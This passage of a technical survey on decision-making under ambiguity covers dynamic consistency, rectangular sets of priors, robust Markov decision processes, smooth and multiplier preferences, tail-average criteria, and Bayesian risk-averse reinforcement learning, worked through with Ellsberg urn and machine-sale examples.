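Now suppose that the agent will hear, after the draw, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, the agent can choose again between red and black. Let $b$ be the probability that a prior gives to black. Updating that prior by Bayes' rule makes the probability of red

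$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+b},$$

which ranges from 1/3 (when $b=2/3$) to 1 (when $b=0$). Red is therefore worth 1/3 and black is worth 0. The agent planned to back black-or-yellow, but on hearing "not yellow" it prefers red.

This breaks *dynamic consistency*. If two plans are the same today, and the agent knows that it will consider the first at least as good as the second whatever it learns tomorrow, dynamic consistency requires it to consider the first at least as good today as well. A Bayesian with a single value of $b$ always meets this condition here, because it prefers black-or-yellow in advance exactly when $b$ is above 1/3, and prefers black after "not yellow" in the same case.

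The maxmin agent changes its mind because black and yellow hedge each other. Fewer black balls mean more yellow ones, so a bet on both colours carries no ambiguity. Learning that the ball is not yellow removes this hedge.

### Enlarging the set until the plan holds

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, found the condition under which a maxmin agent keeps to its plans. They call it *rectangularity*. When the agent will learn whether an event $E$ has happened, a set of priors is rectangular if it contains every mixture of the form

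$$m(E)\,p(\cdot\mid E) + m(E^c)\,q(\cdot\mid E^c),$$

where $E^c$ is the event that $E$ does not happen, and $m$, $p$ and $q$ may be three different members of the set. In other words, the agent must be able to combine one prior's probabilities for the news with other priors' probabilities for what follows each piece of news. The worst case over whole plans is then the same as the worst case taken one step at a time, so backward planning works.

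Their theorem parallels the familiar result that an agent who maximises expected utility at every date is dynamically consistent exactly when it updates by Bayes' rule. The theorem shows that an agent who follows maxmin at every date is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule.

The set of priors for the three-colour urn is not rectangular, but the agent can make it rectangular by adding the missing combinations. One of them takes the probability of "not yellow" from the prior with no yellow balls, and the probability of red given "not yellow" from the prior with no black balls. Both probabilities are one, so the combined prior describes an urn that contains only red balls, although the agent knows that two thirds of the balls are not red.

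| Bet | Value in advance, original set | Value after "not yellow" | Value in advance, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

With the enlarged set, the agent prefers red-or-yellow from the start and never has to change its mind. But it values black-or-yellow at 0, although it knows the chance of winning is 2/3. A narrower set reduces this undervaluation but does not remove it. When Epstein and Schneider let the probability of black run from 1/6 to 1/2, enlarging that set cuts the value of black-or-yellow from 2/3 to 4/9 and leaves red-or-yellow at 1/2, so the ranking still reverses.

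The enlargement also depends on which announcement the agent expects. If the announcement will be about red instead of yellow, the original set is already rectangular and black-or-yellow keeps its value of 2/3. The same bet can therefore be worth 2/3 or zero depending on the expected announcement, even though the agent may have no chance to act on it.

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, derive the enlargement from axioms. They interpret the set as a panel of experts, to which the agent adds experts until the set is rectangular. In the urn example, the agent has to add an expert who believes every ball is red.

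Epstein and Schneider accept that the enlarged set reverses an intuitive choice, and conclude that "in some settings, ambiguity may render dynamic consistency problematic". They also distinguish the probability laws an agent considers possible from the set of priors that represents its choices. The second set may be larger because it also reflects the agent's backward reasoning. On this view, the agent chooses as if the urn might be all red, without believing that it might be.

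They see no such conflict in many economic applications, where ambiguity is naturally about the next step. One of their examples is a quantity that moves up or down by 1 each period, with an ambiguous chance of moving up. Suppose that chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a bet pays 1 if exactly one of the next two moves is up. If the agent thinks the chance is unknown but fixed, the bet is worth at least $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. Under the rectangular set, the chance of moving up can be 0.6 after an upward move and 0.4 after a downward one, so the bet is worth only 0.40. This lower value is reasonable if the agent doubts that the chance stays the same, but too low if the agent knows it does.

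### The charge that the Ellsberg choices are mistakes

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that anyone who treats the Ellsberg choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists "would consider absurd or irrational". They work through the consequences with an urn like this one in an earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008).

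An agent that does not foresee its change of mind can pay for a bet it could have had for free. Suppose it can take red-or-yellow for free, or pay 0.1 for black-or-yellow with the right to switch from black to red later. It pays the fee, since $0.67-0.1=0.57$ is more than the 1/3 it assigns to red-or-yellow. If it then hears "not yellow", it switches to red. Whichever ball is drawn, it ends up 0.1 worse off than if it had taken the free bet.

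An agent that does foresee the change will prefer not to hear the news, because hearing it would leave the agent with red-or-yellow, worth 1/3, instead of black-or-yellow, worth 2/3. It would therefore pay up to 1/3 to avoid the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this especially strange because the usual reason for modelling ambiguity is that the agent lacks reliable information.

They object to rectangularity, arguing that a theory of rational choice should not exclude ordinary kinds of information because they cause trouble. This is not quite fair to Epstein and Schneider, since their theory does give an answer for an agent that has the enlarged set and expects to hear about yellow. But that answer requires the agent to treat a known chance of 2/3 as worthless, which is also hard to defend.

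Al-Najjar and Weinstein think subjects make the Ellsberg choices because they carry their wariness of bets into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. This wariness is sensible in everyday life, where people who offer bets often know more than those who take them, or can influence the odds.

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that each of these patterns is the price of a deliberate choice between three desirable properties:

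- the theory allows any attitude to ambiguity;
- the agent's choices depend only on what can still happen, a property called *consequentialism*;
- the agent is dynamically consistent.

Expected utility has the last two properties, consequentialism and consistency, because it obeys the sure-thing principle, which the Ellsberg choices violate. A theory of ambiguity can fully satisfy any two of the three properties, but not all three. Epstein and Schneider keep consequentialism and consistency but restrict the set of priors. Siniscalchi prefers to give up consistency and have the agent choose the best plan among those it will actually follow. He agrees that an agent that fails to foresee its own reversals is irrational.

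On this account, the agent avoids the news because hearing it leaves the decision to a later self with different preferences, not because the agent dislikes information. If the agent could commit to a plan, information could never hurt, since one possible plan is to ignore it.

Siniscalchi illustrates this with a variation on the example. Without the news, the agent can bet only on red-or-yellow or on black alone, so the best it can get is 1/3. If it gets the news and can commit, it can plan to bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on black if it is not, which is worth 2/3. If it gets the news but cannot commit, it will switch to red and get only 1/3. The inability to commit therefore cancels the 1/3 gain from the information.

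The reply answers the charge of incoherence, but an agent that cannot bind itself to a plan still loses something that a Bayesian would keep. The loss is less serious when the agent can easily commit. An engineer can build a controller that follows whatever plan looked best at the start, whereas a person who hears "not yellow" can always reconsider.

### Updating only the priors that support the plan

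Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, give up consequentialism instead. They point out that a backward planner cannot make both Ellsberg choices in the three-colour urn if it learns whether the ball is yellow before choosing. Once yellow is ruled out, the choice between red and black is the same whether or not yellow would have paid, so an agent that considers only what can still happen must choose the same colour in both cases.

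Their agent instead remembers its plan and applies Bayes' rule only to priors that leave the plan optimal. If yellow would have paid nothing, the agent planned to back red, and it can update every prior. If yellow would have paid, it planned to back black, so it drops the priors that give black a probability below 1/6. The chance of red given "not yellow" then lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Red and black are now both worth 1/3 in the worst case, and the agent is willing to stay with black.

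The same news can therefore lead to different beliefs, sometimes with no overlap. In Hanany and Klibanoff's example, the probability of black starts between 1/4 and 5/12, and the agent has a third option that pays 19/36 unless the ball is yellow. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent can keep to its plan only if it believes the chance of red is at least 19/36 when yellow would have paid nothing, but at most 17/36 when yellow would have paid 1.

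Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such an agent lets sunk costs influence its choices. Suppose the prize is 10, and for a fee of 3 the agent can add a prize for yellow to whichever bet it makes. Paying the fee and planning to bet on black is worth $6.67-3=3.67$, which is more than the 3.33 from betting on red without the fee. The agent therefore pays, and if it learns that the ball is not yellow, it bets on black. If the fee had been 4, the agent would not have paid, and after learning the same thing it would have bet on red. The choice between red and black is the same in both cases, because any fee has already been paid.

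Siniscalchi does not find this example compelling, since the rule is meant to let past choices matter, but he shares the unease about giving up consequentialism. That unease seems justified if beliefs are supposed to summarise evidence, because under this rule they also depend on prizes the agent can no longer win. The rule is easier to accept as a way of sticking to a good plan. Hanany and Klibanoff (2009), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, extend it to other ambiguity-averse criteria, and Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, give algorithms for applying it.

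### The robust Bellman equation

An engineer who can commit a controller to a plan still has to find the plan, and rectangularity turns out to matter here too. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) traces the *robust MDP* back to 1973, but most current work builds on two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. A robust MDP has the usual states, actions, rewards and discount factor, but a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition functions instead of a single one. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest worst-case return:

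$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\dots\big].$$

Suppose that each pair of state and action has its own set of possible transition probabilities, $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, and that every combination of choices from these sets is allowed. Then $\mathcal{P}$ is *rectangular by state and action*. One can picture an adversary that picks the worst probabilities for each pair without regard to its picks elsewhere. The values then satisfy the *robust Bellman equation*:

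$$V(s)=\max_a \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

This has the same form as Epstein and Schneider's recursion, with $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ in the role of the beliefs about the next step. A computer can solve it by *robust value iteration*:

1. Start with any guess for the value of every state, such as zero.
2. For each state and action, find the probabilities in $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ that give the lowest expected value under the current guess.
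3. Replace the value of each state by that of its best action, judged by these worst cases.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge to the unique solution. The best policy chooses one fixed action in each state, so it does not use past transitions unless the designer adds that history to the state or recomputes the sets as data come in.

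### A machine and a buyer

As with the can-collecting robot, averaging and guarding against the worst lead to opposite decisions in the next example. A machine earns 1 per period while it works, and at the end of each period it breaks for good with probability $q$. The discount factor is 0.9. A buyer offers 4.5 for it, today only. The value of keeping the machine satisfies $V=1+0.9(1-q)V$, so

$$V=\frac{1}{1-0.9(1-q)}.$$

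The owner knows that $q$ is either 0.05, which makes the machine worth 6.90, or 0.20, which makes it worth 3.57. An owner who weights the two cases equally values the machine at 5.23 and keeps it, while one who guards against the worst case values it at 3.57 and sells.

Robust value iteration converges to the same figure, 3.57. The higher breakdown rate is the worst case in every round, so each new value is 1 plus 0.72 times the old one. Starting from zero, the first four rounds give 1, 1.72, 2.24 and 2.61, and the tenth gives 3.44.

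The averaging owner keeps the machine as long as it gives the lower rate a probability of at least 0.28. The cautious owner would sell as long as the set includes the higher rate, even if it were almost sure of the lower one.

### Fitting the set to data

In practice, designers usually build the sets around estimates. Let $\hat p$ be the observed frequencies of the next states after a given action. Three common choices are:

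- an interval for each probability, where the worst case puts as much probability as allowed on the worst next states;
- all distributions $p$ with $\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|\le r$, where the worst case moves up to $r/2$ of the probability from the best next states to the worst one;
- all distributions with $\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\log\big(\hat p(s')/p(s')\big)\le r$, a measure of distance called relative entropy.

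After $n$ observations, the third set contains exactly the distributions whose likelihood is at least $e^{-nr}$ times the maximum, so $e^{-nr}$ plays the same role as Epstein and Schneider's $\alpha$ in the previous section's test.

The radius $r$ should shrink as data accumulate. Suppose the owner has records of similar machines, with 10 breakdowns in 100 periods of operation. At the observed rate of 0.10, the machine would be worth 5.26. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, the true rate is within 0.136 of the observed one with at least 95 per cent probability. This gives a range from 0 to 0.236 and a worst-case value of 3.20. A likelihood test at the 5 per cent level, with $\alpha=0.15$, gives a range from about 0.05 to 0.17 and a worst-case value of 3.98.

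The cautious owner sells in both cases until the records rule out breakdown rates above 0.136, the rate below which keeping the machine is worth more than 4.5. If breakdowns continue at 10 per cent, this takes about 1,440 periods of records with the first method and about 320 with the second. Both methods aim at 95 per cent confidence, but the first gives a wider set because it does not account for rare events varying less from sample to sample. The choice of set can matter as much as the decision to plan for its worst member.

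### When the worst case does not split up

Rectangularity by state and action can discard knowledge the agent has. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with a starting state, a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. From the starting state, the first action leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. The good and bad states both lead back to the starting state.

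If $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1, either action alone is worth 0 in the worst case. Choosing between them by coin toss reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is, and is worth 2.37 when $\gamma=0.9$. This is the hedge from Ellsberg's two urns. An agent that treats the two actions as separate unknowns cannot recognize the hedge's value, because it must allow for the possibility that both actions lead to the bad state.

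A weaker condition, *rectangularity by state*, preserves such links between the actions in one state and requires independence only between states. It assumes that the environment's probabilities are fixed before the agent's action is randomly drawn. Robust value iteration still works, but the best policy may have to randomise. Another version treats the transition probabilities as mixtures of a few unknown factors, with the worst case chosen separately for each factor. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that a dynamic programming equation still holds for this version, even though one factor may affect many states.

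Without such structure, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard, as Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013. This means no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the problem remains NP-hard for convex sets, and that without rectangularity no Bellman step shrinks the error in every round. Because one unknown may affect many states, a new action in one state can change which model is worst, and so change the best action in the other states. The best policy may also need memory, since past transitions carry information about the shared unknown.

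A designer can replace such a set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This gives a lower bound on what a policy will earn, but the bound may be loose, as it is for the bet on two moves, which is worth 0.48 but has a bound of 0.40.

Averaging runs into a similar difficulty. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish an unknown model that stays fixed from one that is drawn again every period. The machine illustrates the difference:

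| Rule | Breakdown rate unknown but fixed | Breakdown rate redrawn each period |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 5.23 | 4.71 |
| Worst case | 3.57 | 3.57 |

The average is higher when the breakdown rate is fixed, because a machine with a low rate keeps it and may run for a long time. An ordinary Bellman equation with an average breakdown rate of 0.125 gives 4.71, which is wrong for a fixed rate. Benyamine and colleagues note that finding the best policy for the average over fixed models is NP-hard, but the problem is easy when the model is redrawn. The Bayes-adaptive MDP handles the fixed case exactly but requires a lot of computation.

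They also asked which other ways of scoring a policy would allow dynamic programming over the physical states. They treated the transition probabilities as random and considered scores that depend only on the distribution of the resulting return, such as its average or a chosen percentile. Under some technical conditions, only the average, the worst case and the best case allow this kind of dynamic programming. This helps explain why worst-case planning is so common in engineering. A designer may prefer a compromise, but most compromises require a larger state or a different method of computation.

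### Over-conservatism and best-effort policies

The most common complaint about robust MDPs is that they are too cautious, and rectangularity makes this worse. Suppose a policy relies on ten estimated probabilities with independent errors, each as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that all ten err in the harmful direction is 1 in 1,024, yet the robust Bellman equation gives every one the most harmful value in its set. Osband and Van Roy found the opposite fault in UCRL2, which is optimistic about every state and action at once.

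Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) add in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that most environments are not adversaries. A drone may have to fly in uncertain wind, but the wind does not respond to the drone's policy. They also point out that several policies often share the best worst-case value but differ widely in other cases, and that standard robust planning gives no reason to choose between them.

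Their remedy uses dominance, an idea from game theory. One policy strictly dominates another if it earns at least as much under every transition function in the set and more under at least one. A policy is *best-effort* if no other policy strictly dominates it. Abate and colleagues look for policies that are both best-effort and optimal in the worst case. They prove that such policies always exist when the set is rectangular by state, and they compute them with little more work than robust value iteration.

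In their example, an agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one with a reward of 1 per period. The first action succeeds with probability $\xi$ and the second with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.5. From the rewarding state, the agent falls back half the time. If $\xi=0$, it never reaches the rewarding state, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and a robust planner is indifferent between them. But the second action is better for every other value of $\xi$, so only the policy that always takes it is best-effort. With $\xi=0.25$ and a discount factor of 0.9, that policy is worth 4.50, compared with 2.90 for always taking the first action.

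Ties of this kind are most likely when the set is so wide that some model in it ruins every policy, and the refinement then breaks them without any loss of worst-case value. Otherwise it does little to reduce over-conservatism, because a best-effort policy must still have the best worst-case value. The owner of the machine would still sell for 4.5, since selling is better in the worst case. The refinement would matter only if the buyer offered exactly what the machine is worth at the higher breakdown rate, about 3.57. Selling and keeping would then tie in the worst case, and the owner would keep the machine because it might be worth 6.90. To refuse any higher offer, the owner needs a softer criterion that lets the good case offset the bad one.

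## Criteria between the average and the worst case

The owner in the previous section has an offer of 4.5 for a machine worth either 6.90 or 3.57, and sells to guard against the worst case. A Bayesian who gives the good case a probability of less than 0.28 would also sell. A cautious choice is often also the best choice under some prior, and this is the closest formal link between the Bayesian and robust approaches.

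### The least favourable prior

Let $U(\delta,p)$ be the expected utility of a decision rule $\delta$ under a prior $p$ from the set $C$. A maxmin agent solves the problem on the left below. The problem on the right reverses the order, so the prior comes first and a Bayesian who holds it then chooses the best rule.

$$\max_\delta\,\min_{p\in C}U(\delta,p)=\min_{p\in C}\,\max_\delta U(\delta,p)$$

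By the minimax theorem, the two sides are equal if there are finitely many models, $C$ is closed and convex, and the agent may randomise among finitely many rules. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, rely on a more general version from 1952 and note that exchanging the order of maximisation and minimisation is not always valid. When it is valid, the prior that solves the right-hand problem is called the *least favourable prior*, and the maxmin rule is an optimal rule under that prior.

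The least favourable prior depends on the decision. In one of Hansen and Sargent's examples, the agent sees data and says which of two models produced them. If a correct answer pays 1 under either model, the least favourable prior gives each model a probability of 0.5. If the payment for recognising the second model falls to 0.5, the probabilities become 0.22 for the first model and 0.78 for the second. The maxmin agent equalises its expected payoff under the two models, so it now names the second one more readily. A Bayesian would do that only if it thought the second model more likely.

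Sometimes no single prior fits two related choices. Suppose an agent believes that the chance of red in Ellsberg's unknown urn is between 1/3 and 2/3, and judges each bet by its worst case. It prefers a bet with a known 0.45 chance of winning to a bet on red, as would a Bayesian who puts the chance of red below 0.45. It also prefers the known bet to a bet on black, which a Bayesian would do only if they put the chance of red above 0.55. If the agent can toss a coin to choose between red and black, it wins half the time whatever the chance of red, so it turns down the known bet. The least favourable prior is then a 1/2 chance of red.

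The theorem supports the Bayesian position, because in a single decision that meets its conditions, a Bayesian with a suitable prior could do whatever the cautious agent does. If that prior gives every model some weight, no other rule does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1952 that people inspect the least favourable prior and ask whether it is credible.

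But the theorem does not imply that the agent believes this prior. Hansen and Sargent treat the prior as a device for finding a robust rule, since it changes with the payoffs and the available options. The prior may also fail to single out the cautious choice. A Bayesian who assigns red a probability of 1/2 is indifferent between betting on red, black or the coin toss, but only the toss guarantees an even chance.

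### Smooth ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep a prior $\mu$ over models but do not simply average over it. Let $U(f,\theta)$ be the expected utility of option $f$ if model $\theta$ is true. Their agent ranks options by

$$V(f)=\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,\phi\big(U(f,\theta)\big).$$

If the increasing function $\phi$ is a straight line, the criterion is ordinary expected utility. If $\phi$ is concave, the agent dislikes options whose expected utility varies a lot between models, just as a risk-averse person dislikes variable payoffs.

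Klibanoff and colleagues' main reason for the smooth model is that it separates the agent's beliefs from its attitude to ambiguity. In maxmin, a wider set $C$ can mean poorer information, greater caution or both. Suppose an economist asks how a contract would change if a worker became more averse to ambiguity but had the same information. Maxmin gives the economist no clear way to alter $C$, while in the smooth model the economist changes $\phi$ and keeps $\mu$ fixed. Klibanoff and colleagues describe a person whose best guess is that an expert has a 20 per cent chance of being the best informed, but who trusts this guess less than a 20 per cent chance in a lottery and so acts on it more cautiously.

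They show that an agent whose attitude to ambiguity does not change when every option improves by the same amount of utility must have a linear or exponential $\phi$. The cautious version is $\phi(x)=-e^{-kx}$ with $k>0$. Converted back into units of utility, it gives an option the value

$$-\frac1k\log\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)\,e^{-kU(f,\theta)}.$$

With equal weights on the two breakdown rates, the machine is worth 4.96 if $k=0.2$, so the owner keeps it. If $k=1$, it is worth 4.23 and the owner sells. The decision changes at about $k=0.62$. As $k$ falls towards zero, the value approaches the average, 5.23. As $k$ grows, it approaches the worst case, 3.57, which depends only on which models have positive weight in $\mu$ and not on how large those weights are.

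Critics can object that the model's axioms involve bets on which probability distribution is the right one, which nobody may ever be able to settle. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that observable events, such as which of several experts turns out to be the best informed, can stand in for the distributions. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, avoid the problem by deriving the model from preferences over ordinary options. They are particularly interested in an agent who believes that enough data would reveal the true distribution.

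The smooth criterion can also use a posterior in place of the prior. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) applies it to a posterior over the distributions that might have generated a data set, as a less extreme alternative to planning for the worst of them.

### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Maxmin treats all the priors in its set equally and ignores the rest. In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini replaced this sharp boundary with a cost $c(p)$ for each distribution:

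$$\min_{p}\Big\{\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))+c(p)\Big\}.$$

Economists call these *variational preferences*. If the cost is zero inside a closed, convex set and infinite outside it, the formula reduces to maxmin. Hansen and Sargent instead start from a reference model and let the cost rise with relative entropy, the measure of distance introduced earlier. Their version is called *multiplier preferences*.

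They argue that an agent that relies only on its best guess may overlook dangers it could have planned for, while one that looks only at bad outcomes may choose an extreme policy that does poorly in normal times. The penalty lets the agent consider any distribution, but one far from the reference model affects the decision only if it would do a lot of harm.

When the doubt is about the prior, the agent evaluates an option by

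$$\min_\nu\Big\{\sum_\theta\nu(\theta)\,U(f,\theta)+\xi\sum_\theta\nu(\theta)\log\frac{\nu(\theta)}{\mu(\theta)}\Big\},$$

where $\nu$ is an alternative prior and a smaller $\xi$ means more caution. The solution multiplies each model's weight by $e^{-U(f,\theta)/\xi}$ and rescales the weights to add up to one, which shifts probability towards models where the option does badly. The minimum is exactly the exponential smooth value with $k=1/\xi$.

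In the machine example with $\xi=5$, the worst alternative raises the weight of the high breakdown rate from 0.50 to 0.66. The expected value falls to 4.70, and the penalty adds back 0.26, for a total of 4.96, as before. With $\xi=1$, the weight rises to 0.97, the expected value falls to 3.69, and the penalty adds back 0.54, for a total of 4.23. An owner who instead limits relative entropy, with no penalty within the limit, sells if the limit exceeds about 0.10.

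The two approaches give the same number for different reasons. Klibanoff and colleagues' agent trusts its prior over models but dislikes how much expected utility varies across them, whereas Hansen and Sargent's agent doubts the prior. Hansen and Sargent also use a second penalty, on changes to the probabilities within each model, for an agent who suspects that none of its models is right.

### Percentiles and tail averages

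An engineer with a posterior over transition probabilities may find it easier to state an acceptable chance of disappointment than a curve or a penalty. Erick Delage and Shie Mannor proposed such a criterion for MDPs in 2010. The return $V^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ depends on the unknown model, so it has a posterior distribution. The engineer chooses a small probability $\varepsilon$ and looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed level $y$:

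$$\max_\pi\max\big\{y:\Pr(V^\pi\ge y)\ge 1-\varepsilon\big\}.$$

The guarantee is easy to explain, but it does not depend on how bad the excluded cases are. It can also jump as $\varepsilon$ changes. The machine's guaranteed value is 3.57 when $\varepsilon$ is below a half and 6.90 when it is a half or more.

The *tail average*, or conditional value at risk, is less abrupt. It is the mean return over the worst share $\tau$ of the posterior:

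$$\max_x\Big\{x-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(x-V^\pi,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For the machine, the worst 75 per cent is all of the bad case and half of the good one. Its average is $(0.5\times3.57+0.25\times6.90)/0.75=4.68$, so the owner keeps the machine. The owner sells if the average covers less than about the worst 69 per cent.

A tail average is also a maxmin value, taken over all priors that give no model more than $1/\tau$ times its posterior probability. When $\tau$ is 75 per cent, the high breakdown rate can have a weight of up to 2/3, compared with its posterior probability of 1/2. The designer can therefore specify the set of priors by choosing one prior and $\tau$.

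A posterior can also supply the uncertainty set for a robust MDP. With a uniform prior on the breakdown rate, the previous section's records of 10 breakdowns in 100 periods give the machine a posterior average value of about 5.17. The rate is below 0.162 with 95 per cent posterior probability. Planning for the worst rate between 0 and 0.162 therefore gives a value of 4.07, which the machine reaches or exceeds with the same probability.

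This method becomes too conservative when there are several unknowns. If ten unknowns have independent posteriors and each has its own set, each set must contain about 99.5 per cent of its posterior for all ten sets to contain the true values with 95 per cent probability. Because the sets are rectangular, the worst case also assumes that all ten errors occur together, so the policy's true fifth-percentile return may be much higher than its worst-case return. Marek Petrik and Reazul Russel addressed this in 2019 by shaping the sets to the values of the states, so that the sets protect only against errors that would reduce the return.

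### Which of these allow backward planning

As the previous section explained, Benyamine and colleagues found that few ways of scoring a policy allow dynamic programming over the physical states. Their results for the criteria discussed here are:

| Criterion | Unknown model stays fixed | Model redrawn each period |
|---|---|---|
| Average | No | Yes |
| Worst case | Yes | Yes |
| Percentile | No | No |
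| Tail average | No | No |
| Exponential smooth | No | No |

The "yes" entries assume that uncertainty about different states is independent and, for the worst case, that the set of possible models is convex. Percentile planning is NP-hard in both columns. It is still unknown how hard it is to find the best policy for the tail average and the exponential criterion.

The proof shows that a suitable criterion must meet two conditions. The first is that multiplying every return by a constant must multiply the value by the same constant, which the exponential criterion does not satisfy. Suppose the machine and an offer of 4.98 for it will both arrive next period, and $k=0.2$. Discounted to today, the machine is worth 4.49 and the offer 4.48, so the owner plans to refuse. Next period, however, the machine is worth 4.96, so the owner accepts. Lowering $k$ to 0.18 next period would prevent this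 reversal. But transition probabilities also scale down future returns, by different amounts for different next states, so no schedule for lowering $k$ over time works in general.

The second test requires the value of two independent returns together to equal the sum of their separate values. Tail averages fail this test. The average of the worst half is 3.57 for one machine but 8.81 for two machines with independent breakdown rates, because the two are unlikely to both be bad. A planner that values each machine separately and adds the results would get only 7.14.

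A simpler compromise, the *α-maxmin* rule, takes a weighted average of an option's worst and best expected utilities. The owner keeps the machine if the weight on the worst is below 0.72. This rule has a similar problem. An agent who applies it to a whole plan may later abandon the plan, as Fan, He and Wu (2025) note in *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model*. The investor in their model foresees this and chooses only plans that it will later carry out.

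One solution is to enlarge the state, for instance with the agent's belief, which requires the extra computation described earlier. Another is to apply the criterion separately at each step. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) does this for a version of smooth ambiguity that Nengjiu Ju and Jianjun Miao developed for asset prices. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* penalises discounted relative entropy over time, with the stated aim of making preferences recursive and dynamically consistent.

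*Bayesian risk MDPs* take the step-by-step route with a posterior $\mu$ over models. Let $\rho_\mu$ be the tail average over that posterior. The values satisfy

$$V(s)=\max_a\,\rho_\mu\Big(\sum_{s'}P_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]\Big).$$

Taking the tail average at each step makes the problem easy to solve by value iteration, but the result is no longer the tail average of the total return. Averaging over the worst 75 per cent at each step gives the machine a survival probability of 0.85, so it is worth $1/(1-0.9\times0.85)=4.26$ and the owner sells. Averaging once over the worst 75 per cent of the whole return gave 4.68. The step-by-step value is lower because it is calculated as if the breakdown rate were drawn again each period. The owner's decision can therefore depend on a choice made for ease of computation.

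### How the caution fades with data

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) studies how this kind of caution changes as an agent learns. It uses a posterior because planning for a single worst case is inflexible, especially if that case is unlikely.

Their first result compares a policy's value in the Bayesian risk MDP with its true value. On average it is too low, by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ observations, so four times as much data halves the shortfall. At each step, the agent underestimates the expected value of the next state by a multiple of its standard error:

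| Share of the posterior averaged | Shortfall at each step, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| Worst 75 per cent | 0.42 |
| Worst 50 per cent | 0.80 |
| Worst 10 per cent | 1.75 |
| Worst 1 per cent | 2.67 |

These shortfalls are discounted and summed over the steps. Suppose a machine's true breakdown rate is 0.10 and it is worth 5.26. After 100 periods of records, an owner who averages the worst tenth values it at 3.95 on average and would typically sell it for 4.5. After 400 periods, the average value is 4.61, and the owner would typically keep the machine at that price offer of 4.5. The formula is accurate only for large samples, and it describes an average. With one uncertain transition, an owner who averages the worst half still overestimates the machine's value about a fifth of the time.

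Wang and Zhou then built a learning algorithm on posterior sampling. At the start of each episode, the agent draws several models from the posterior and solves the equation above with these models in place of the full posterior. It draws two models for the worst half, five for the worst fifth and ten for the worst tenth, so the tail average is the lowest value among the models drawn. This is the minimum rule that Strens left out when he proposed combining several draws.

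One experiment used bandits with ten arms whose payoffs depended on three observed features. Over 200 runs, averaging the worst half or the worst fifth gave lower regret than Thompson sampling. Averaging the worst tenth gave the lowest regret after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000, so strong caution helped only while data were scarce.

The other experiment used *Frozen Lake*, a game on a grid of 16 squares with four holes. The player slides sideways half the time and may need many attempts to climb out of a hole. Wang and Zhou varied the chance that each attempt succeeds and ran every method 500 times.

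| Rule | Models drawn per episode | Computing time (seconds) | Chance of escape at which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 1 | 10.5 | none |
| Worst 50 per cent | 2 | 13.0 | none |
| Worst 20 per cent | 5 | 21.0 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| Worst 10 per cent | 10 | 33.9 | 0.2 |
| Worst 1 per cent | 100 | 253.4 | 0.1 |

All three milder rules beat posterior sampling at every setting. Caution helped more when the holes were more dangerous, but the agent does not know in advance how dangerous they are. At an escape chance of 0.1, the most cautious rule was only slightly better than averaging the worst tenth and took more than seven times as long.

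The theory supports the method less strongly than these results do. For bandits, Wang and Zhou proved a bound on ordinary regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, but includes a factor of about 7,000 for the worst half and more than $10^{14}$ for the worst tenth. The proof also requires the agent to exaggerate its uncertainty, which made results much worse in the experiments. For MDPs, the proof covers a version with an added exploration bonus, not the algorithm they tested on Frozen Lake.

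### Choosing how averse to be

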